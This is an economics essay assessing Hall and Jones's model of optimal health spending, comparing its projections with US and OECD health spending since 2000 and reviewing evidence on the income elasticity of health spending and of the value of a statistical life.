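In the published paper, Hall and Jones take the curvature parameter γ from research on other choices, such as how much to save, rather than from health data. This is a strength when testing the utility function, because they did not tune γ to produce a rising health share. But using this value assumes that the same curvature applies to decisions about saving and survival.

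Hall and Jones tried other methods in their drafts. In the runs labelled "VSL growth" in the table, γ is set so that VSL grows 1.6 times as fast as income.

| Version | Basis for γ | γ | Optimal health share in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 draft, simple model | Health shares in 1950 and 2000 | 1.71 | Nearly 30% |
| 2004 draft, full model | VSL growth | 1.58 | 27% |
| 2004 draft, full model | Other research | 2 | 34% |
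| 2005 draft, full model | VSL growth | 1.62 | 29% |
| 2005 draft, full model | Other research | 2 | 33% |

The runs with γ near 1.6 and the draft runs with γ at 2 give fairly similar projections for 2050, but the paths to them differ. With γ near 1.6, the optimal share rises much more gently than the actual share did between 1950 and 2000, and actual spending is below the optimum for most of that period. The draft runs with γ at 2 match the historical record exactly, but only because Hall and Jones give every age group in every year its own intercept.

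Those intercepts are odd because they make flow utility negative for the youngest children and for teenagers, as though those years were worth living only for the sake of later ones. The model can fit low spending on infants, whose lives are cheap to save, only if infancy is a bad time of life. Hall and Jones offer a more natural explanation, that the health system misses opportunities to save infants. The published paper uses a single intercept, and its planner spends much more on the youngest children than the country actually did.

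### An optimum is not a forecast

Misallocation of this kind makes it harder to infer preferences from the health share. The model describes what a planner would do, but actual spending also reflects insurance, medical prices and what doctors recommend, so it could rise for reasons unrelated to the curvature of utility.

Jones (2002), in *Why Have Health Expenditures as a Share of GDP Risen So Much?*, had already built a model of this kind, which combines medical advances with a Medicare-like programme that pays the health expenses of the elderly. Together, these reproduce the rise in American health spending from about 5 percent of GDP in 1960 to nearly 14 percent, along with the rise in life expectancy. If this model and Hall and Jones's fit the same facts, a rising health share alone cannot show that utility is sharply curved.

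Hall and Jones reply that technology is only a proximate cause. Nobody has to use an expensive treatment just because it exists, and companies develop new treatments because people will pay for them. They also point out that the health share has risen in almost every advanced country, despite very different ways of paying for care. American insurance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. This shared rise is weaker evidence that the increase was optimal, since most rich countries shield patients from the cost of care.

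Chandra and Skinner (2011), in *Technology Growth and Expenditure Growth in Health Care*, give a reason to doubt that it was. They distinguish treatments that work well for most patients from those of uncertain value, such as days in intensive care for the chronically ill. Costs grow fastest in countries that adopt the less effective treatments, while health improves most in countries that adopt the effective ones. Some of the rise in spending may therefore have extended life very little. The Incidental Economist's *Counterpoint* finds the Hall and Jones mechanism plausible but does not call a share of 30 percent optimal, given the many market failures in health care. It also asks why Norway and Luxembourg spend far less on health than their wealth would predict.

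Hall and Jones also assume that the utility function stays the same for a century. Jones has since questioned this. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) argue that people tire of any fixed set of goods but that new goods can raise the ceiling on utility. If so, the marginal utility of non-health spending may fall more slowly than in the Hall and Jones model, which would keep the health share lower. But new goods also make life better, which raises the value of living longer, so the net effect could be to raise or lower the health share.

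### The evidence that Hall and Jones cite

Besides the research behind γ = 2, Hall and Jones cite two kinds of evidence in their favour. Comparisons between countries suggest that health spending rises proportionally more than income. Two studies of wages, by Costa and Kahn for the United States and by Hammitt, Liu and Liu for Taiwan, suggest that VSL grows roughly twice as fast as income. Hall and Jones also observe informally that well-paid people with desk jobs seem to exercise more than badly paid people, even though their time is worth more.

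Hall and Jones cite evidence that, contrary to their prediction, health spending rises much less than proportionally with income among individuals in the United States. They suggest that insurance hides the predicted effect, because insured patients do not have to choose between care and other goods, and they predict that careful research would find it.

The published paper leaves out one unfavourable result that both drafts discuss. Viscusi and Aldy compared some 60 VSL studies from 10 countries and found that VSL rises by 0.5 or 0.6 percent when income rises by one percent. The drafts describe this as the opposite of what the wage studies found. At a life-year ratio of 6, an elasticity of 0.6 would imply a curvature of only 0.43.

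## Health spending since 2000 against the model's projections

Hall and Jones used data up to 2000, and in their baseline the optimal health share passes 30 percent by 2050. About half of that period has passed. The American share has risen since 2000, but more than four-fifths of the increase came before 2010.

### The American record

The official figures come from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. National health expenditure was 13.3 percent of GDP in 2000 and 17.2 percent in 2010, according to Conversable Economist's *US health care expenditures* (2025). It reached 18.0 percent in 2024, or $15,474 per person, according to Hartman, Martin and colleagues' *National Health Care Spending Increased 7.2 Percent In 2024* (2026).

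These totals include investment in research, buildings and equipment, which made up 4.5 percent of health spending in 2024. Hall and Jones leave investment out, and so does the table. Its figures come from the World Health Organization, via IndexMundi's *United States*, up to 2019 and from the accounts in Hartman and colleagues after that. Each row covers a five-year period.

| Health spending without investment, % of GDP | 1st year | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
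|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| 2005–2009 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| 2010–2014 | 16.3 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.3 |
| 2015–2019 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.8 |
| 2020–2024 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 17.2 |

Health spending's share of GDP rose by 2 percentage points between 2000 and 2003 and by 1.3 points between 2007 and 2009, but hardly changed in the years between. Both periods of growth include a recession, and the share rises in recessions because health spending keeps growing when GDP stalls. In the Hall and Jones model, by contrast, a fall in income lowers the life-year ratio v, which should lower the optimal health share, at least when γ is 2. We can therefore learn very little about the curvature of utility from movements over a few years.

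The largest jump came during the pandemic, when national health expenditure rose from 17.7 percent of GDP in 2019 to 19.7 percent in 2020. Most of the extra money was emergency funding. Government public health activities and a category made up largely of federal relief for health care providers grew by a combined $302 billion, about three-quarters of that year's increase in health spending. Without that $302 billion, and with GDP growing as it had in 2019, the share would have been about 17.4 percent. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains that the share then fell because GDP expanded rapidly in 2021 and 2022 while health spending grew at more typical rates. The relief money was almost gone by 2024, so that year is a reasonable end point.

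### Changing the denominator

Hall and Jones divide health spending by consumption plus government purchases rather than by GDP. They say that leaving out investment matters conceptually but hardly changes the numbers. That is fair for a comparison over fifty years, but the omission matters a good deal for the years since 2010.

In the US national accounts, consumption and government purchases together came to about 84 percent of GDP in 2000, 89 percent in 2010 and 85 percent in 2024. The 2010 figure is high because private investment had collapsed in the recession while government purchases had held up. Dividing the shares in the table by these percentages gives health's share of consumption plus government purchases, which was 14.9 percent in 2000, 18.3 percent in 2010 and 20.2 percent in 2024. The 2000 share is close to the 15.4 percent that Hall and Jones calculated from the accounts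 as they stood in early 2004.

On this measure, the share continued to rise after 2010, but more slowly, by about 2 percentage points in fourteen years compared with 3.4 in the ten years before.

A straight line from 15.4 percent in 2000 to 30 percent in 2050 passes through 22.4 percent in 2024, so health spending is about 2 percentage points below even a cautious reading of the projection. But Hall and Jones assumed that income would grow by 2.31 percent a year, and it has grown more slowly. Real GDP per person, in 2017 dollars, was about $50,000 in 2000, $54,300 in 2010 and $68,500 in 2024. Consumption plus government purchases per person grew by only about 1.4 percent a year. Income in 2024 was therefore at the level projected for about 2014, when the straight line is at 19.6 percent. Health spending is slightly above the projection for that level of income.

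### From the health share to curvature

The simple version of the model turns these shares into an estimate of γ. At the optimum, s/(1 − s) = ηv. If the health production elasticity η stays constant, then s/(1 − s), the ratio of health spending to everything else, must grow by the same percentage as v. Growth in v depends on curvature and on how fast non-health consumption grows:

growth in v ≈ (γ − 1 + 1/v) × growth in consumption.

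Between 1950 and 2000, s/(1 − s) rose 3.3-fold while consumption rose 2.8-fold. If v was 6 in 2000, it must have been about 1.8 in 1950, which requires a γ of 1.85. This value matches the simple model's result assuming medicine caused two-thirds of the gain in life expectancy.

The next table repeats the calculation for later periods, with v still set to 6 in 2000. The last column uses national health expenditure and GDP instead.

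| Period | Health share, Hall and Jones's denominator | Yearly growth in non-health consumption per person | Implied γ | Implied γ using GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2000 | 5.2% to 15.4% | 2.1% | 1.85 | not calculated |
| 2000–2010 | 14.9% to 18.3% | 1.0% | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| 2010–2024 | 18.3% to 20.2% | 1.2% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 2000–2024 | 14.9% to 20.2% | 1.1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |

With GDP as the denominator, the implied curvature after 2010 is 1.1, which is almost log utility. With the denominator Hall and Jones intended, it is 1.6, fairly close to their preferred value of 2. The figure of 9.2 for the previous decade is implausibly high because GDP per person net of health spending barely grew between 2000 and 2010, while the health share rose quickly.

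People's utility functions don't change enough in a decade to move γ from 3.4 to 1.6, so the swings must come from something else that affects health spending, such as recessions, prices, insurance or medical technology. Over ten or fifteen years, such factors can easily outweigh the effect of curvature. The estimate for the full 24 years is steadier, with γ slightly above 2. The two denominators give nearly the same result because consumption and government purchases made up almost the same share of GDP in 2024 as in 2000.

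The estimate of 2.3 for γ depends on two assumptions, so it should not be treated as a measurement. The first is that the health share rose only because people valued their lives more as they got richer. The second is that spending was optimal, or at least equally far from optimal, at the start and end of the period. If ageing or insurance pushed spending up, the true γ is lower. The oldest baby boomers turned 65 in 2011, so ageing was probably adding to spending throughout the period when the share was rising more slowly.

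Log utility fits the same record less well. It implies that v grew by only about 4 percent between 2000 and 2024, while s/(1 − s) grew by 45 percent. Something other than the rising value of life would then have to explain nearly all of the increase in s/(1 − s).

### The average rich country

The plateau was clearer in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Their health spending grew faster than their economies through the 1990s and 2000s. According to the OECD's *Health expenditure in relation to GDP*, the average share then stayed at around 8.8 percent of GDP from 2013 to 2019, peaked at 9.6 percent during the pandemic and was about 9.3 percent in 2024.

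In the model, if the health share s and η are both constant, v must be constant too, which requires γ = 1 − 1/v. When v is 6, γ is 0.83, however fast consumption grows. The six years before the pandemic, when the share was flat, therefore imply less curvature than log utility. Extending the period to 2024 raises γ to between 1.2 and 1.4 if non-health consumption grew by 1 to 1.5 percent a year. These estimates are rougher than the American ones because they use GDP as the denominator and rely on an American life-year ratio.

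The timing of the plateau suggests that government policy had more to do with it than preferences did. After the financial crisis, health spending growth in the OECD slowed to near zero between 2010 and 2012 as countries adopted measures to contain public spending. Freezing hospital budgets because of a debt crisis doesn't show how much citizens value another year of life.

Health spending's share of GDP has also followed different paths in different countries. Germany's has risen fairly steadily, and Korea's rose almost every year for two decades, reaching 8.8 percent in 2022. Italy's has fallen below its pre-pandemic level. Averaging these countries produces a smooth line that hides their differences, so a single γ fitted to the average doesn't describe any of them.

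### Why did growth slow?

In 2010, CMS expected health spending to keep rising as a share of US GDP. Extended to 2024, that forecast gives 21.2 percent, compared with the actual 18 percent, according to Brookings' *Has the United States bent the health care cost curve?* (2026). Cutler and Klarnet's *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?* (2026) calculates that the difference was worth nearly $1 trillion in 2024 alone. Starting from the 2010 share, the simple model with γ at 2 and constant η would have predicted about 20.5 percent, which is also too high.

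A pause in the growth of health spending's share of GDP can be temporary. National health expenditure was 13.4 percent of GDP in both 1995 and 2000 but 15.5 percent by 2005, in the series published in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health spending as a percentage of GDP*. Running the calculation above in 2000, using the previous five years, would have given a γ of about 0.83 and a badly wrong forecast for the next decade. The more recent slowdown has lasted much longer, though, and Cutler and Klarnet date its start to between 2005 and 2010. They find that spending growth slowed for all the major payers, so a single change to Medicare or private insurance is unlikely to be the cause. They attribute part of the slowdown to technology that makes treatment cheaper and more effective, and the Brookings summary describes the change as apparently permanent.

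Health spending barely changed as a share of GDP between 2018 and 2024, largely because health care prices rose more slowly than other prices. Health care prices rose by about 15 percent, while prices across the whole economy rose by about 23 percent. After adjusting for prices, Americans used 26 percent more health care, while real GDP grew by 16 percent. If health care prices had kept pace with other prices and people had bought the same amount of care, the share in 2024 would have been about 19.2 percent instead of 18.0.

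Cheaper care does not by itself reconcile the slowdown with the model, because a fall in the price of care leaves the optimal health share unchanged when η is constant. Each dollar buys more care, but one percent more spending still lengthens life by the same percentage, so a planner would spend all of the savings on more care. If insurers and governments instead kept the savings, spending fell further below the optimum, and the slowdown reflects their budgets more than it reflects utility.

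A falling η would lower the optimal share directly, and the fall needn't be large. For γ = 2 to fit the actual record from 2010 to 2024, η must have fallen by about 6 percent if the share is measured with Hall and Jones's denominator, or 18 percent if GDP is the denominator.

Life expectancy shows some sign of such a drop. Between 1950 and 2000, health spending per person rose about ninefold in real terms and life expectancy rose by 13 percent, a gain of 0.054 percent for each one percent of extra spending. Between 2000 and 2024, spending nearly doubled and life expectancy rose from 76.9 to 79.0 years, a gain of 0.042 percent for each one percent, or about a fifth less. The comparison is crude because it attributes the effects of better technology, less smoking and overdose deaths to spending. But it is consistent with the strongly diminishing returns in the full model, whose forecast of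 about 81.5 years in 2050 is still on track.

If returns to medicine did fall, v must have grown faster than the health share suggests, and the data since 2000 would imply a curvature above 2.3. Evidence of diminishing returns therefore does not support explaining the slowdown by low curvature.

I would be false to say the data can choose between these explanations.

Lower curvature, weaker returns and tighter budgets would all have the same effect on the health share. The decade before 2010 counts against low curvature as the main cause, because the same people with the same preferences raised the share quickly while their incomes grew very little.

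### Paths to 2050

The slowdown may already be ending. Health spending grew by more than 7 percent in both 2023 and 2024, mainly because people used more care. Monthly estimates in *Health spending growth rate has slowed gradually in recent months* (Miller and Daly, 2026) put health spending at 18.4 percent of GDP in May 2026. The share was last below 18 percent in July 2024. *National health expenditures, 2024* (Hardiman, 2026) attributes part of the growth in spending to expanded insurance subsidies, which drew millions of people into private plans and expired at the end of 2025.

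CMS now expects health spending to rise from 18.4 percent of GDP in 2025 to 20.6 percent in 2034, according to *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, a summary by the budget watchdog CRFB. CMS's previous projections, *National Health Expenditure Projections 2024-2033*, put the share at 20.3 percent in 2033, so the outlook has hardly changed. The 2010 forecast was far too high, which is a reason for some scepticism about the new one. If the new forecast overshot by the same proportion, the share in 2034 would be about 17.5 percent, below its 2025 level.

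The table below sets out what the simple model would predict. Each path starts from the actual share in 2024.

| Assumptions | 2034, % of GDP | 2050, % of GDP | 2050, Hall and Jones's denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility, income growth of 1.4% a year | 18.3 | 18.8 | 21% |
| γ = 2, income growth of 1.4% | 19.9 | 23.0 | 26% |
| γ = 2, income growth of 1.4%, η falls by a fifth by 2050 | 18.8 | 20.1 | 23% |
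| γ = 2, income growth of 2.31% | 21.1 | 26.5 | 30% |

With γ at 2, the health share reaches 30 percent by 2050 only if income growth returns to its 1950 to 2000 pace. If income keeps growing at its pace since 2000, a share of 26 percent in 2050 would fit the model just as well. That corresponds to 23 percent of GDP, or an increase of about 0.2 percentage points a year. Conversable Economist's *Bending the curve of health care costs at last* (2026) quotes a projection that the American share will grow at that rate between 2028 and 2038, and the OECD share at half that rate.

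Forecasts for other countries also show health spending rising. The OECD's *Healthcare quality improving but financial pressures rise* (2025) forecasts that public spending on health will grow by 1.5 percent of GDP by 2045, and *Forecasting total and cause-specific health expenditures for 116 health conditions in Norway* projects that Norwegian spending will rise from 10.6 percent of GDP in 2022 to 14.3 percent in 2050. Both attribute much of the increase to ageing populations, which would raise spending under any utility function, so these forecasts will be weak support for a high γ even if they come true.

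A health share that stayed at 18 percent of GDP would be more informative. If the share were still 18 percent in 2034, after another decade of income growth at 1.4 percent, γ = 2 would require η to have fallen by about 14 percent in ten years. Returns to health spending seem to have fallen by a fifth over several decades, so such a fast drop would be hard to believe without direct evidence from medicine.

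## How much of the rise in health spending comes from income

A rising health share supports a sharply curved utility function only if rising income causes the increase. New treatments, wider insurance, an older population or higher prices for care could also raise the share, even under log utility. To separate the effect of income from these other causes, researchers need to know how much more people spend on health when only their income rises.

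### The elasticity the model needs

The income elasticity of health spending is the percentage by which health spending rises when income rises by one percent. Income growth raises the share of income spent on health only if this elasticity is above one.

The simple Hall and Jones model implies a particular value. At the optimum, health spending equals η·v·c, and v·c is the dollar value of a year of life. If the health production elasticity η stays constant, health spending grows in step with that value, by ε = γ + 1/v percent for each one percent of consumption growth. Income is consumption plus health spending, so its growth is a weighted average of the two, and

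income elasticity of health spending = ε/(1 − s + sε).

If γ = 2, v = 6 and the health share s is 18 percent, then when consumption rises by 1 percent, health spending rises by 2.17 percent and income by 1.21 percent. The income elasticity of health spending is therefore 1.79.

| Curvature γ | Income elasticity of health spending |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1 (log) | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.79 |
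| 3 | 2.28 |

For income to explain the whole rise in the American share between 1950 and 2000, the elasticity must have averaged about 1.95.

An elasticity above one can't last forever, because health spending would eventually absorb all income. *Forecasting total and cause-specific health expenditures for 116 health conditions in Norway* therefore assumes that it falls to one by 2050. The Hall and Jones model doesn't require this assumption, because the elasticity in the formula above approaches one as the health share grows.

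### Comparisons between countries

Early studies compared countries at a single date and mostly found income elasticities of health spending above one. Joseph Newhouse found this in 1977, and Hall and Jones cite a 2000 survey by Gerdtham and Jönsson that reports the same result. *Health Care Expenditure and Income* (Baltagi, Lagravinese and colleagues, 2016) shows the same pattern in raw data for 167 countries, with elasticities of 1.04 in 1995 and 1.15 in 2012. But rich countries also tend to have older populations and more insurance than poor ones, so these elasticities include the effects of age and insurance as well as income.

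Following each country over time removes the effect of fixed differences between countries. Baltagi and colleagues estimate a separate income elasticity for each country between 1995 and 2012, allowing each its own time trend, and find an average of 0.84. The average falls to 0.78 when they also remove influences common to all countries, such as new medical technology. For a mainly Western European group, the elasticity is then indistinguishable from zero.

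The panel estimates don't rule out an effect of income on Europeans' health spending. Income in a rich country grows fairly steadily, so a time trend absorbs much of the effect of long-run growth. The remaining variation in income comes mostly from booms and recessions, and health budgets respond slowly to those. Baltagi and colleagues find evidence of a long-run relationship between income and spending, but eighteen years is a short time in which to measure it. The panel estimates are a good reason to distrust the older elasticities above one, but they are less useful for predicting how spending changes when incomes double.

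### Oil prices and hospitals

*Income and Health Spending* (Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2013), the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of income, uses the oil boom and bust of the 1970s and 1980s. Oil rose from $3.35 a barrel in 1970 to $37.38 in 1980, then fell to $15.04 by 1986. The paper compares 99 local economies in the American South, 30 of which had large oil wells. When the price rose, incomes grew faster in places with more oil, for reasons unrelated to health. If hospital spending also grew faster there, income is the likely cause.

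The comparison is valid only if places with and without oil would otherwise have been on similar paths. In 1970, before the boom, oil reserves were not significantly related to local income, population, hospital beds or hospital spending. People then moved to the oil areas for work. Most of the newcomers were young and rarely used hospitals, so Acemoglu and colleagues adjust both income and spending for the age of the population.

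The estimated income elasticity of health spending is 0.72, with a 95 percent confidence interval that reaches 1.13. At 0.72, income growth between 1960 and 2005 would have lowered the American health share from 5 to about 4 percent of GDP. At 1.13, it would have raised the share by half a percentage point, compared with an actual increase of 11 points. Estimates based on changes over whole decades are similar but less precise. The same method can detect elasticities above one, since it finds them for luxuries such as recreation.

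In the table above, the central elasticity estimate of 0.72 corresponds to a γ of about 0.5, and the top of the confidence interval corresponds to log utility. With γ = 2, the elasticity is 1.79, which is five standard errors above the central estimate. Adjusting for the period's lower incomes and smaller health share widens the gap, because γ = 2 then implies an elasticity of about 2.1.

This evidence against sharply curved utility is weaker than it looks, because the extra income did not reach everyone. It came almost entirely from additional jobs, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that oil prices should have had little effect on the incomes of people on Medicare. People aged 55 and over account for 38 percent of hospital days. If, as an extreme case, none of them became richer and their spending did not respond, the elasticity for everyone else would be 0.72/0.62, or about 1.16, and the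 top of the interval would be about 1.8. That correction is too large, since many people over 55 still work, but it moves the central estimate from γ = 0.5 to roughly log utility, and γ = 2 can no longer be ruled out.

It is also unclear how much extra care the money bought. Hospitals in richer areas spent more on staff and employed a larger proportion of highly trained nurses, but they did not admit more patients or add beds. Some of the extra spending may have gone to higher pay.

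### Does insurance hide the effect?

Hall and Jones attribute the weak link between income and health spending among individual Americans to insurance. The link is also hard to interpret because poor people tend to be sicker.

The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which assigned families to different insurance plans in the 1970s, included a small test of how income affects health spending. Some families received an unexpected payment of up to $250 for one year, and it had no significant effect on their use of care. But $250 barely changes what a family can consume over a lifetime, so a planner with any of these utility functions would hardly have responded either.

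Moran and Simon (in a 2006 study that Acemoglu and colleagues describe) used a better source of variation in income. A quirk in the Social Security rules gave some retirees larger pensions than others born at nearly the same time. The retirees' use of prescription drugs rose more than in proportion to their income. Medicare did not generally cover such drugs before 2006, so Hall and Jones would expect an income effect to show here. This is one study of one kind of care, but it supports their claim that insurance hides the effect elsewhere.

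The elasticity can also be low among individuals but higher for the country as a whole. Frankovic and Kuhn (2023), in *Health insurance, endogenous medical progress, health expenditure growth, and welfare*, build a model of the American economy in which it is 0.19 for individuals and 1.05 for the nation. This gap does not require sharp curvature, since their γ is only 1.1.

Using insurance to explain the missing income effect also weakens Hall and Jones's inference from the rising health share. If insured patients don't weigh care against other goods, their spending is weak evidence of how they value the two, and this applies to the national total as much as to individual bills.

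### What a local shock misses

Suppose income rises by 10 percent across the whole country. People spend 7 percent more on existing treatments, and the larger market leads companies to develop new ones, which add another 5 percent to spending, so the national elasticity is 1.2. Now suppose income rises by an extra 10 percent in one oil town. The town spends 7 percent more than its neighbours, but new treatments reach the neighbours too, so comparing the town with its neighbours gives an elasticity of 0.7.

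The oil study has this limitation. Acemoglu and colleagues include a separate effect for each year, which removes anything that changed everywhere at once. Otherwise they would credit income with every scientific advance that happened to arrive while incomes were growing. But the year effects also remove the effect of any innovation that national or world income growth caused. They also remove the effect of national policies that a country votes for because it is richer, such as a more generous Medicare programme, since these apply in every town.

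Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that these missing effects are large. They argue that if higher incomes encourage medical innovation, richer areas should also adopt new technology faster, but they find no sign of this. The elasticity of the number of technologies in use is −0.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is fairly informative. Their estimates for particular technologies, such as open-heart surgery, are too imprecise to be of much use. As for political effects, they note that Medicare spending per beneficiary grew 7.9 percent a year between 1975 and 2005, close to the 7.6 percent for overall health spending per person.

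*On-line Appendix for Income and Health Spending* (2011) also gives a theoretical argument. Companies direct research towards markets that are growing relative to others. If the income elasticity of health spending is below one, health care becomes a smaller part of the economy as incomes rise, and research should move elsewhere. The argument is sound if the true elasticity with existing technology is below one. It is weaker if the elasticity measured in the oil towns was low only because of insurance or the source of the extra income. A new treatment also often adds to total spending, so medical research could raise the health share even if it grew no faster than other research.

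Research has shifted towards health. Jones reports that health rose from around 7 percent of American research and development in 1960 to more than 25 percent in 2006, and medical equipment and drugs from 4 percent of patents in 1963 to over 13 percent in 1999. This fits the reply that new technology is itself a response to demand. But the patent figures come from a paper by Jeffrey Clemens about insurance. Clemens and Olsen, cited by Frankovic and Kuhn, later attributed 20 to 30 percent of innovation in medical equipment and devices between 1965 and 1990 to the introduction of Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Demand does seem to drive medical research, but insurance created some of that demand.

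Hall and Jones also have trouble using innovation to explain the low local estimates. In their health production function, better technology works like cheaper care. Each dollar buys more health, but η doesn't change. So innovation gives the planner no particular reason to raise the health share, and the elasticity in an oil town should be close to the national one.

Frankovic and Kuhn use a different function, in which progress raises the return to spending. One percent more care lowers death rates by 0.01 to 0.05 percent in 1965, depending on age, and by 0.04 to 0.2 percent in 2005. With such a function, returns can diminish quickly while technology is fixed, and innovation can restore them. But for γ = 2 to produce a local elasticity of 1.13, returns would have to diminish steeply, with a doubling of health spending under existing technology cutting η almost in half.

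### Other explanations for the increase

Technology is the usual explanation for most of the rise. In an influential 1992 analysis, Newhouse estimated the effects of income, insurance, ageing and other factors. Together they left most of the increase unexplained, and he attributed much of the remainder to new medical technology. That remainder also includes any errors in the other estimates and any innovation that rising incomes paid for. The Incidental Economist attributes between one-third and two-thirds of the growth in spending per person to technology. If technology is the main cause, spending should rise when new treatments appear, in rich and poor areas alike, whatever the curvature of utility.

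**Slow productivity growth** raises the price of care. William Baumol observed that a nurse or a string quartet can't easily produce more per hour, yet their wages have to keep up with those in industries where output per hour is growing. In Frankovic and Kuhn's model, which includes this effect, the price of care rises 29 percent relative to other goods between 1980 and 2000, almost the same as in the official data. Even if people bought just as much care at the higher price, this could raise the health share by at most about 30 percent, while the share in Hall and Jones's data rose by 64 percent between 1975 and 2000.

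Insurance lowers the price that patients pay. Americans paid about 55 percent of health costs out of pocket in 1960 and 15 percent in 2005. Patients in the RAND experiment responded only modestly to price, so for years economists treated insurance as a minor cause of rising spending. But the experiment covered too few people to change how hospitals behaved. Frankovic and Kuhn report that Amy Finkelstein's 2007 study of Medicare's introduction found an effect more than six times larger than the experiment implied, because hospitals expanded and new ones opened. Extrapolating from that result, Finkelstein attributed about half of the rise in spending per person between 1950 and 1990 to the spread of insurance.

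The out-of-pocket share can't fall much further, so on this account growth in the health share should have slowed once coverage was nearly complete. It did slow after 2010. Under a sharply curved utility function with constant η, the health share should have kept growing as long as incomes did.

Ageing contributes least to the rise in health spending. The Incidental Economist reports that it explains at most a few percentage points of spending growth after accounting for income and insurance.

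Nearly every explanation for rising health shares predicts a rise across countries, so Hall and Jones's observation that shares have risen under very different health systems doesn't favor income over other causes. New treatments, for example, spread across borders, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that American insurance may even have raised spending abroad by encouraging research whose results other countries adopted. Evidence that the share rose fastest where incomes grew fastest would favor income, but the country-level estimates that put the income elasticity of health spending below one give little sign of that.

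### Splitting up the increase

Some economists have built models that include several causes of the rise in health spending. They start with conditions in 1965 and change one cause at a time to its 2005 level to see how much of the rise it produces alone. The rest comes from interactions between the causes. For example, a new heart operation adds more to spending if patients are also richer and insured.

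Fonseca, Michaud and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for the Rise of Health Spending and Longevity*, attribute most of the rise in health spending to income and insurance, and relatively little to technology. Earlier versions of the paper gave quite different results. The table shows the published results as Frankovic and Kuhn report them, along with those from a 2013 draft by Fonseca and colleagues and from the first version, Fonseca Benito, Michaud and colleagues' *On the Rise of Health Spending and Longevity* (2009).

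| Share of the rise in spending, 1965–2005 | Income | Insurance | Technology | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Benito and colleagues, 2009 | under 10% | 29% | 24% | 37% |
| Fonseca and colleagues, 2013 draft | 4% | 6% | 30% | most of the rest |
| Fonseca and colleagues, 2021 | 29% | 37% | 9% | 26% |
| Frankovic and Kuhn | 19% | 18% | 6% | 59% |

(Frankovic and Kuhn's figures add up to slightly more than 100 percent.)

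Essentially the same team, studying the same forty years, attributed 4 percent of the rise in health spending to income in one version and 29 percent in another, so it is hard to place much confidence in any single estimate.

The income column shows how much income contributes to the rise in health spending, not to the rise in its share of GDP. In Frankovic and Kuhn's model, GDP per person grew 2.5-fold between 1960 and 2005 and health spending 7.9-fold. If the income elasticity were exactly one, income would account for about 22 percent of the increase in spending and none of the increase in the share. A figure of 29 percent corresponds to an elasticity of only about 1.2. Attributing every interaction in the 2021 results to income as well raises its contribution to 55 percent and the elasticity to about 1.7, close to what γ = 2 implies.

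There is no correct way to divide the interactions among the causes. In Frankovic and Kuhn's model, changing insurance alone explains 18 percent of the rise in health spending, but holding insurance at its 1965 level while everything else changes removes 63 percent of the same rise.

These models can't settle the curvature of utility, γ, because economists have to choose it before running them, and the choice affects how much of the rise in health spending income explains. Frankovic and Kuhn set γ at 1.1 and report that a higher value makes income growth more important and insurance less so.

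### How much weight the health share can bear

Frankovic and Kuhn's model allows a check on the method, because γ in their simulated economy is known to be 1.1. Health spending there rises from about 5 to 16 percent of GDP, much as it did in reality. Someone who saw only those figures and attributed the whole increase to the rising value of life, as in the simple Hall and Jones calculation, would conclude that γ was about 2.3, given a v of 6 at the end of the period. This estimate is too high because part of the increase comes from insurance, technology and their interactions with income.

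The next table shows how the estimate for the United States changes if income explains only part of the rise in health spending between 1950 and 2000. The rise is again measured by the ratio s/(1 − s), which grew 3.3-fold. "Half" means that income alone would have raised the ratio 1.8-fold, and other causes multiplied it by about 1.8 again.

| Part of the rise due to income | Implied γ |
|---|---|
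| All | 1.85 |
| Half | 1.35 |
| A quarter | 1.10 |
| None | 0.83 |

With log utility, income growth accounts for about a sixth of the rise in health spending. Taken at face value, the oil study supports the estimate in the bottom row of the table or a lower one. Counting the innovation that higher income may have paid for would raise the estimate, but nobody has measured by how much.

The top row is a rough upper bound on γ, because insurance almost certainly raised the health share. The true γ could exceed 1.85 only if other factors, such as falling returns to medical care or tight public budgets, held the share down by more than insurance and technology raised it. The health share is therefore moderately good evidence against a curvature of 3, but poor evidence for 2 over 1, the choice that matters most for the value of life in a much richer economy.

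## The income elasticity of the value of life across countries

VSL gives a more direct test of curvature than health spending, which depends on insurance, prices and technology as well as on utility. At a life-year ratio of 6, log utility implies an income elasticity of VSL of about 1.2, and γ = 2 implies about 2.2. In a country with a tenth of American income, VSL should then be about a fifteenth of the American figure under log utility and about a 150th under γ = 2, a difference that should be detectable even in poor data.

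### The main estimates

Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many VSL studies and estimate how VSL varies with income. The largest is the OECD's, with 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries between 1970 and 2023. It regresses the logarithm of VSL on the logarithm of GDP per person, and the coefficient, which is the income elasticity, is 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.55. Controlling for each study's method and the age of its data lowers the elasticity to 1.02, and using only differences between countries within the same year gives 1.14.

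The OECD also estimates the elasticity by comparing each country with itself at different dates. This gives 1.62, but the interval runs from −1.54 to 4.79, which is too wide to be useful.

Surveys produce higher elasticities than actual choices do. The OECD's range is 1.33 to 1.45 for surveys and 0.71 to 1.35 for studies of wages and purchases.

The low estimate that Hall and Jones left out of their published paper, 0.5 to 0.6, comes only from wage studies. Viscusi and Aldy (2002), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, took one estimate from each of about 50 such studies, and the confidence intervals in all six of their models lie below 1. They also reran four earlier meta-analyses on their own set of studies. The published elasticities had ranged from 0.46 to 1.66, but the new ones were all between 0.51 and 0.61. As they conclude, the earlier disagreement came mainly from the choice of studies.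 Their own figure would probably change with a different set too.

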